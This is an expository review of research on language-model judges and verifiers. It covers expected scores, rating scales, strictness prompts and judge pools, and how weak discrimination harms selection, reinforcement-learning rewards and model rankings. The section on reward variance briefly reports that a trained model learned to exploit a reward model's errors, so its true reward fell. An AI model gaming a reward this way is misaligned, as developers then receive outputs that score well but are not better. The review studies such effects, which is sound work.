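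### Probabilities of "yes" and internal activations

Girrbach and colleagues found that judge models gave generous, often tied scores, so they tested three alternatives. The first is the expected score. The second is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. The third is a probe, a small classifier they trained on the judge model's internal activations at the point where it would write the rating.

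The accuracy rows below give the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties in the written scores count as half. The correlation rows compare scores with ratings from people or GPT-4 on up to seven sets of single answers.

| Judge model and measure | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, accuracy | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
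| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy | 76% | 80% | 75% | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B, accuracy | 78% | 82% | 74% | Not tested |
| Phi-4, correlation | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B, correlation | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B, correlation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Not tested |

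The expected score improved discrimination between pairs for three of these four models but made it much worse for Qwen3 14B. On a task of ranking 22 answers to the same prompt, the expected score raised Llama's correlation with GPT-5 mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45 but lowered Qwen3's from 0.40 to −0.15. A developer should test the expected score on labelled outputs before relying on it. Prometheus, another model in the experiment, failed completely with both the expected score and the "yes" question because it didn't follow prompts that asked for only a rating or only a yes or no.

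Using the probability of "yes" as the score improved accuracy for two models and lowered it for the other two. For all four, it correlated less with graded quality than the written score did. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because the question asks only whether an answer is good, and an excellent answer and a decent one can both get a confident yes. Suppose five answers deserve ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and receive "yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. The probabilities rank the answers correctly, but their correlation with the ratings is only 0.89, because the steps between the probabilities don't match the steps between the ratings. Girrbach and colleagues point out that real-valued scores can be shifted and rescaled freely, but neither operation changes a correlation.

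Kwok and colleagues observed the same saturation in robotics. Scores from TOPReward, a method based on the model's probability of "true", tended to reach 1.0 almost as soon as a task began, so they couldn't show further progress. Their rank correlation with the order of the steps was 0.57, compared with 0.97 for expected scores that used a 20-level scale and were averaged over five calls.

Probes recovered information missing from Qwen3's expected scores, but they did not always improve accuracy. With Phi-4, a probe raised accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench from 59% to 88% but lowered it on RewardBench from 83% to 76%. Probes also need training data. Girrbach and colleagues used either preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 or pairs in which a strong model had written one answer and a weak model the other. The second kind is easy to produce, but a probe trained on it might learn to detect the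 strong model's style instead of quality.

### What a discrete score loses

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem with a theorem that two different probability distributions over scores can produce the same discrete score but different expected scores. The two made-up answers above are an example.

The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. The expected score can still lose information. For example, a judge that is certain of an 8 and one that is evenly split between 7 and 9 both have an expected score of 8. The lost information is also about the model's own assessment, which may not match the output's quality.

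TrustJudge asks the judge model for a score on a 100-point scale, calculates the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. The main test is the conflict ratio, the share of answer pairs for which the judge's separate scores disagree with its direct comparison of the two. With Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. But a pair also counts as a conflict if the scores tie and the comparison has a winner, so breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts without making the judge better at telling good answers from poor ones.

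A comparison with human-checked reference scores is more informative. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the ordinary score was for 45% to 57% of answers, depending on the judge model (50% for GPT-4o). The method made judges more consistent with themselves, but there is little evidence that it made their five-point scores more accurate.

In the same tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a conflict ratio of 29.7%, while a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a ratio of 58.8%. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged that version's ability to judge.

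### Missing reference answers and vague scale points

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that judges score generously because they see each answer in isolation, but they did not repeat the test with reference answers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides more direct evidence that supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks improves judges' scoring. Scoring also improved when the rubric ran from the highest score to the lowest, or when its levels were labelled with letters or Roman numerals.

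A second answer can also give the grader a point of comparison. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 90.5% when it saw both answers and named the better one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 68.6% in that format, so a small model may not be able to use the extra context.

Low agreement between human and model scores on open-ended tasks may reflect a narrow range of answer quality as well as the lack of a reference answer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models with 12 human raters. On a 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for sentence similarity but only 0.52 for answers from MT-Bench. The paper attributes such low values partly to the lack of a reference. Yet the average gap between human and model scores was smallest on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale. Range restriction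 would produce this combination of low agreement and a small gap if the 25 MT-Bench answers were of similar quality.

Vague scale points may also make scores bunch together, since a rubric that doesn't explain the difference between a 7 and an 8 leaves the judge model to decide. But clearer descriptions don't necessarily spread the scores out. In the blog post *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes a test in which GPT-OSS 120B rated explanations written by four language models. The coherence rubric described all five levels, from no logical flow to every sentence building on the one before, yet the four models' averages were still between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5. The explanations may simply have been coherent, but vague levels can't fully explain the peak.

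Detailed prompts often change severity instead. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy stayed about the same. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found a similar effect with a GPT judge, whose average score for the same answers fell from 7.04 to 6.6 when a detailed rubric replaced a minimal prompt. The scores from JudgeLM, a model trained for judging, hardly changed. The ranking of outputs may not change much either. When Son and colleagues tried two other prompts in their mathematics experiment, the scores shifted, but the GPT-OSS judges' rankings correlated above 0.9 with the originals. Those rankings used averages of 64 calls, so single scores may be less stable.

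### Longer scales and finer scores

A longer scale reduces ties, but this alone doesn't improve discrimination. Across the 12 judge models that Girrbach and colleagues tested, moving from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale lowered the average tie rate from 53% to 36%. Strict agreement, which counts ties as wrong, rose from 34% to 43%, but accuracy with ties counted as half correct rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. Llama 70B gained more than three points, while five of the other models lost up to one point.

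Wang, Zhang and Choi increased the number of score levels from 9 to 99. GPT-4o's most likely scores then tied in 20% of pairs, up from 17%, probably because the model kept giving the same few scores. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7% with the most likely score and from 88.0% to 86.7% with the expected score. The extra levels helped when the researchers rounded the expected score to a whole number. They raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 75.0% to 78.5%, because rounding to one of 99 levels discards less detail than rounding to one of nine.

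Kwok and colleagues report a larger benefit from finer scores. Using Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, they measured how often a verifier scored a successful record of an agent's work above a failed one for the same task. This accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as they increased the number of score tokens from 1 to 20. The average score gap between successful and failed records, divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799, which suggests a small effect.

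A judge model may also distinguish fewer levels of quality than its scale has numbers. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that in ELITR-Bench, an earlier benchmark, GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated only three levels of human-rated quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. A shorter scale is easier to interpret, but it can't add distinctions that the judge didn't make on the longer one.

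Changing a scale's endpoints can change the average score even when the outputs stay the same. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade its own answers on 13 scales, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. On a set of difficult user requests, the average score was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale, 93.3 with a 0–10 scale and 88.3 with a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across all sets and scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale.

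Awkward scale limits caused the largest shifts. With a scale from 6 to 7, an average of 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points, but with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. Rounding is a plausible reason, because a judge that writes 7 instead of 7.2 for a perfect answer gives it only 80 points after conversion. When Kim and colleagues compared judge models by AUROC, stronger and larger ones generally separated outputs better. The shifts between scales, however, show only that the averages moved.

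Researchers disagree about which scale is best, partly because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the highest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. Their measure of agreement falls when a grader is harsher or more lenient than people, as well as when it ranks outputs differently. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so only the range varied, not the number of available levels. Liu, James and colleagues used rank correlation to compare five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each range was best for at least one combination of judge model and dataset. Choosing the range using labelled examples gave better results on new examples than always using 1–5 or 1–10. The evidence therefore favours testing a few scales over adopting a standard one when the goal is to separate good outputs from poor ones.

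### Separate criteria and repeated calls

A single question such as "Is this solution correct?" combines several issues, and the judge model may base its score on only one of them. Kwok and colleagues replaced it with three questions: whether the agent met all the requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. Some of this gain may come from averaging more scores rather than from using different criteria. Comparing the result with the average of three repeated calls on one criterion would separate the two effects.

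Separate criteria help only if they produce different scores. In Feuer and colleagues' study, judge models gave nearly the same ranking on most pairs of criteria, so averaging them would add little. Separate criteria also don't prevent bunching. Overton used a separate prompt for each of nine criteria, and every model's average for relevance was still 5.00. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges compressed their scores for individual essay traits, which rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average when the human label was one point higher. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern for whole essays, where judges overrated weak work and underrated strong work.

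Calling the grader repeatedly helped it separate good outputs from poor ones on Terminal-Bench, but with diminishing returns. The accuracy of expected scores rose from 74.7% with one call to 77.5% with 16. Averaging also helped discrete scores, because averages tie less often than whole numbers. Their tie rate fell from 26.7% to 5.5%, but 16 discrete scores were still only about as accurate as one expected score. As with repeated scoring of essays, more calls reduce random variation but don't correct consistent errors.

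### Pools of judge models

Pooling several judge models could cancel out errors they don't share. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues tested this with six small judge models on ten combinations of dataset and scale. The table shows the average rank correlation with human labels.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Six judges with equal weights | 0.304 |
| Best single judge for each combination | 0.341 |
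| Fixed weights based on the judges' errors | 0.341 |
| Weights learned for each output | 0.383 |

Weighting the judges equally worked less well than using the best judge alone. One reason is that weak judges count as much as strong ones. Another is that the pooling method multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose one judge gives an answer an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, while another gives 0.1% and 99.9%. A plain average puts the chance of a 5 at 40%, but multiplying puts it at only 6%, so a single judge that gives a score a very low probability can nearly rule it out.

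Learned weights clearly improved discrimination over equal weights. Their advantage over the best single judge was less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.088. When Liu and colleagues added six more combinations, the advantage was 0.039 and unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison favors the single judge, because the best one is picked for each combination with hindsight. Learning the weights requires human labels.

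If every judge in a pool scores every output, a judge who is harsher by a constant amount lowers all the averages equally, so the ranking stays the same. But if a harsh judge scores some outputs and a lenient one scores the rest, an output can rank lower just because the harsh judge scored it. A correction for severity made on one benchmark may not work on another. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

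### Instructions to be strict

Asking a judge model to be strict, the simplest response to generous scores, can lower the average and widen the spread without improving discrimination. If a strict prompt turned all of Grader A's sevens into threes and its eights into sixes, its average would fall from 7.95 to 5.85 and its standard deviation would triple to 1.9. Its AUROC would still be 0.54, because every pair of outputs would keep its order.

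Overton added three lines to the prompts telling the judge, GPT-OSS, to be harsh but fair. The average scores fell on almost every criterion and the scores spread out, which Overton regards as an improvement. The explanations had no gold labels, so the test can't show whether the new differences were correct. For coherence, the gap between the best and worst of the four models grew from 0.05 to 0.87 points. Most of that increase came from GPT-OSS's own explanations, whose average fell from 4.86 to 3.63, although Overton had included GPT-OSS as a strong model. Overton noticed that GPT-OSS scored its own explanations unusually harshly, so much of the added spread may be specific to this judge.

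Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared model scores with human scores in *Beyond Consensus*. Six judge models rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. In some runs, the models were told to be strict. In others, a strict and a lenient copy of the same model exchanged scores and reasons over several rounds, and the researchers averaged the two copies' final scores.

| Method | Essays: average score | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average score | Summaries: rank correlation |
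|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.409 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.447 |

The strict instructions lowered the averages but hardly changed the correlations. They also made the scores less accurate, because the single judges were already harsher than the human raters. Debate between a strict and a lenient judge reduced the correlation on both tasks. Song and colleagues found that the strict judge had more influence, pulling the final score well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave on their own. Debate between two neutral judges reduced the correlation less, but they still ranked the essays and summaries no better than one judge alone.

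## What weak discrimination costs when scores select, train or rank

Graders A and B each give 35 of the 200 outputs a score of 9. A developer who keeps only those outputs keeps 15 poor ones with grader A and none with grader B. A grader like A does more harm when good outputs are rare, and the harm takes different forms in selection, training and rankings of AI models.

### Accepting only the highest scores

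Let b be the base rate, t the share of good outputs that the grader accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the share of poor outputs that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Among N outputs, N × b are good, and the grader accepts N × b × t of them. It also accepts N × (1 − b) × f poor ones. The share of accepted outputs that are good, known as precision, is therefore:

precision = b × t / [ b × t + (1 − b) × f ]

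If the pass mark is 9, A passes 20% of good outputs (t = 0.20) and 15% of poor ones (f = 0.15). At a base rate of 50%, A's precision is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.075) = 57%. At a base rate of 10%, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.135) = 13%. B passes 35% of good outputs (t = 0.35) and no poor ones (f = 0), so its precision is 100% at any base rate.

| Pass mark | Base rate | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|
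| 9 | 50% | 57% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 52% | 65% |
| 8 | 10% | 11% | 17% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by t / f. For outputs that A scores nine, this ratio is only 1.33, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.33 to 9, which corresponds to the 13% in the table.

B's 100% precision is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 100 poor outputs. A grader with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none of them a 9. At a base rate of 10%, a 3% false-positive rate would lower B's precision to 56%. A developer who expects mostly poor outputs therefore needs many labelled poor ones to estimate the false-positive rate f. B also rejects 65% of good outputs at this pass mark, which the limits used in one-sided verification would not allow.

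### Choosing the best of N answers

Many AI systems generate several answers to a task and submit one that a verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that the submitted answer is correct. Each of N independent answers is correct with probability p. The system picks at random among the accepted answers and submits nothing if the verifier accepts none. With a = p × t and s = p × t + (1 − p) × f, the chance of success is:

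S = (a / s) × [ 1 − (1 − s)^N ]

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other part, a / s, is the verifier's precision, which doesn't depend on N. Once the verifier almost always accepts something, more samples stop helping.

The table shows the formula's results for A and B on a task where 10% of answers are correct. The last two columns use another of Iyengar's formulas, which covers systems that submit the highest-scoring answer and break ties at random.

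| Answers generated | At least one is correct | A, accept only 9 | B, accept only 9 | A, highest score | B, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% | 30% | 12% | 38% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 13% | 97% | 13% | 98% |

With A, choosing among a hundred answers raises success only from 10% to 13%, although at least one of them is almost always correct. When the system submits the highest-scoring answer, precision at the top of the score range limits its success rate. That precision can be higher or lower than the average precision of a yes/no verdict. On the mathematics set MATH-500, choosing the answer with the best combined score from many judges and reward models succeeded 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judge verdicts. On the science questions of GPQA, selection by the same combined score succeeded only about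 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call.

Filtering can do harm when there are few answers to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an AI agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt. When a verifier rejected attempts scoring below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the rejected work was correct and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates these rates from a small labelled pilot, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

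The formula describes one task, so a developer has to average it over tasks of different difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B solved a MATH benchmark problem in 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With far more attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98%, but choosing the most common answer still succeeded only about 43% of the time.

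Calling the verifier repeatedly raises the limit only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority vote of nine. On MATH-500, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The increase was proportionally slightly larger for wrong answers, and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, so a majority vote mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with four answers and 4.8 points with 64.

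A verifier's error rates can also change with the model that writes the answers. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models also passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at a fixed threshold. This pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed. Developers can't make the same adjustment to fixed tests, which have no threshold.

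### Gains across pairs of solvers and verifiers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a verifier's usefulness by its gain:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the solver

The solver is the model that writes the answers. A verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time if the solver is, but its gain is zero because it selects nothing. Substituting the formula for precision gives:

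verifier gain = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / s

The gain is zero if t equals f and negative if the verifier prefers wrong answers. With a pass mark of 9, A gains 7 points and B gains 50 at a base rate of 50%; at 10%, A gains 3 points and B gains 90. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also find that the loss from an imperfect verifier depends on t − f, known as Youden's index. Their analysis limits how far the selected answers may differ from what the generator usually writes. As they relax this limit, the loss eventually levels off, and only a better verifier can reduce it further.

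Lu and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts real gains. In each of 144 solver-verifier pairs, the solver wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The predicted gains matched the measured ones more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

The full study covers nine sets of tasks and 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models gained least from verifying their own answers, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

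The gains from self-verification may also be small because models that have already checked their work find little more on a second pass. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1 to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation by preventing the first check, and keywords are only a rough sign of checking.

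Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but a model can't easily check a factual answer without the relevant information.

### Equal rewards in group-relative training

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer i gets an advantage:

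advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 7, 8, 8 and 9 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four answers receive an 8, the standard deviation is zero, as is every difference from the average, and training software sets the advantages to zero. The rewards then contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, so the model learns nothing about which answer was best from the computing time used on that group.

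Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges trivial differences. Rewards of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 give the same advantages as 7, 8, 8 and 9. If the differences of 0.1 are noise, training follows the noise as strongly as it would follow real differences in quality.

A and B have the same histogram, so for prompts where half of the answers are good, they produce equally varied rewards. In a large group, a good answer has an average advantage of (8.00 − 7.95) / 0.63 = 0.08 with A and (8.35 − 7.95) / 0.63 = 0.63 with B, so B's rewards favour good answers eight times as strongly. C's rewards vary far more than either's, but its average advantage for good answers is zero. The reward design in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reflects the need for rewards to vary when answers differ in quality and to be higher for better answers.

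### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be slow to improve the model being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ across the answers the model being trained is likely to give to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the gradient also depends on how far apart they are. If all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero.

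The training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a proven lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 10 times higher. The bound also applies to the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. The theorem assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human preferences. One of the six was perfectly accurate because they built it from the true reward, shrinking the differences between answers' scores but keeping their order. The table shows some of the rewards, adjusted to a common scale.

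| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the trained model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall, because the trained model learned to exploit their errors.

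After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in the true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

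Reward variance also depends on the model being trained. If a reward is 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise, its variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. That is 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time but about 0.01 for one that succeeds 1% of the time, so the first model would learn much faster from the same reward. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to the trained model can't capture this dependence.

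High variance without accuracy did not help. One of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest variance for every language model and the largest increase in its own reward, but the true reward did not increase accordingly because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

These experiments mostly used a method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO's division would enlarge small differences within a group, so the theorem applies less directly to GRPO. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with GRPO, however. Exact ties remain a problem for both methods. When scores are used for selection, choosing the answer with the highest reward is optimal if the reward model ranks answers perfectly, however small the differences are.

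### How many groups give no signal

With a yes/no reward, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that all eight outputs in a group get the same pass/fail grade is under 1% if the model succeeds half the time, 43% if it succeeds 10% of the time and 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time. Hard prompts, where the model has most to learn, are therefore often wasted, as are very easy ones.

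In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this for a small Qwen3 model that rewrites search queries. They had the untrained model write eight versions of each query, then applied several rewards to the same search results. The last column shows how often the search found the answer among its top three results after training.

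| Reward | Groups whose rewards vary | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% |
| Yes/no: did the search find the answer? | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| A few levels of search success | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded search success | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search success plus a rubric based on expert judgements | 43.9 to 44.6% | 73.6 to 74.0% |

Under the yes/no reward, 93.5% of groups gave no signal. In a separate count, all eight versions failed in about 18% of groups, which suggests that all eight succeeded in most of the others.

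In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the graded search reward made over six times as many groups usable, but the trained model did no better than the original question. Adding the rubric increased the share of usable groups only slightly, yet raised success by about two points. The content of the reward therefore mattered as well as its variety.

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in agents that search the web to answer questions. The basic reward gives partial credit for word overlap with the correct answer, but in 41 to 48% of groups, depending on model size, every answer still received the same reward. Adding a score for search quality, based on a judge model's comparisons, reduced that share to between 23 and 33%. The reduction was largest in groups where every answer was wrong.

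ARBOR raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.2 points over ordinary GRPO. It also did better than DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards. This is evidence that many of the recovered groups carried useful information. The new score had only a small weight, and larger weights worked less well, probably because errors in the judge's comparisons then competed with the reward for correct answers.

A checklist is another way to get more varied rewards. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a yes/no verifier has two reward levels, while a checklist with suitable weights can have a different level for each combination of verdicts. Ten yes/no criteria allow up to 1,024 levels, or 11 if all weights are equal. Averaging over criteria also reduces random errors, but not errors that the criteria share.

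### Criteria that separate the answers

Many criteria contribute nothing to training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the model, had the same verdict for every answer in a group. If rewards are a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same number of points to every answer and to the group's average, so no answer's advantage changes.

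A fixed criterion separates answers less well as training succeeds, because the model learns to satisfy it every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the checklist at every step. A language model compares the current answers and proposes new criteria. The method then drops every criterion on which all answers in the group get the same verdict, and keeps those whose verdicts have the largest standard deviation within the group.

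Standard deviation alone is a risky guide, because a judge model that scored at random would also produce a large one. Yu and colleagues limit this risk by also rewarding correct final answers, but their selection step doesn't check whether a criterion agrees with correctness. ARBOR includes such a check. It admits a new criterion only if its scores vary within the group and correlate with how well the answers match the correct one, and it later removes criteria that stop meeting either condition.

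Yazdani and colleagues instead use an item response model to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates answers. The reward is the quality that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, so two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with this method and three alternatives:

| Reward | Average share of rubric points earned |
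|---|---|
| Fixed points | 73.8% |
| Weights based on variance across answers (DIVA) | 73.1% |
| Fixed points rescaled by contrast across answers (POW3R) | 74.7% |
| Item response model | 75.5% |

Weighting by variance did slightly worse than fixed points. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The item response model's advantage over fixed points in criteria satisfied was 1.7 percentage points here, but −0.2 and +0.1 points with two other language models.

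The method also saved time when the judge model checked only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they were likely to be about the current answers. Each training step took about a quarter less time on two of the datasets, and the average score stayed within 0.1 points of that from ordinary training with all criteria. As with the graded response model, however, a criterion can separate answers sharply on the estimated scale and still reward the wrong thing.

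### Ranking AI models by average score

As with yes/no verdicts, a weak grader can still rank AI models correctly when its scores are averaged over many outputs, provided that it treats equally good outputs alike, but it needs more outputs to do so than a strong grader. If a share q of a model's outputs are good, its expected average score is 7.90 + 0.10 × q from Grader A and 7.55 + 0.80 × q from Grader B. The expected gap between a model with 60% good outputs and one with 40% is 0.02 points with A and 0.16 with B. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the developer needs about 7,900 outputs from each model with A and about 120 with B.

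A grader's severity doesn't affect how it ranks models if it is the same for all of them. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, two independent judge models rated answers from versions of a model trained with different rewards. One judge gave averages of about 0.64 and the other about 0.86, but both ranked the version trained without the expert rubric last. They ranked three versions with different rubric weights in different orders, but the averages for those versions differed by less than 0.002 when the search returned three results.

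If a grader is harsher on one model than on another, the difference does not cancel out when the models are compared, and weak discrimination makes it more harmful. With grader A, a model whose outputs are all good scores only 0.10 points above one whose outputs are all poor. If A is 0.05 points more lenient towards one model, perhaps because that model writes longer answers, the model's average score rises as much as if its share of good outputs were 50 percentage points higher. With grader B, the same leniency is equivalent to about 6 percentage points. If the leniency puts the models in the wrong order, scoring more outputs would only make the developer more confident in that order.

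A verifier that accepts more wrong answers from its own model family can reverse a ranking in the same way. As a made-up example, suppose model X is correct 60% of the time and model Y 50%, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both. It accepts 20% of X's wrong answers but 50% of Y's, because Y's solutions resemble its own. The verifier then accepts 0.54 + 0.08 = 62% of X's answers and 0.45 + 0.25 = 70% of Y's. The differences that Lu and colleagues found between families make this kind of error plausible.

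*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes a way to detect whether a grader treats systems unequally, and tests it on machine translation. The method converts automatic scores to the human rating scale, then calculates how far each translation system's average converted score is from its average human rating. The range of these errors measures the unequal treatment. If a grader overrates one system by 0.3 points and underrates another by 0.2, the range is 0.5, and a smaller difference between those two systems' scores may be an artefact. Repeating the calculation on separate parts of one system's ratings shows how much of the range could be due to chance. The method requires human ratings for every system being compared, because ratings for one system can't show how the grader treats another.
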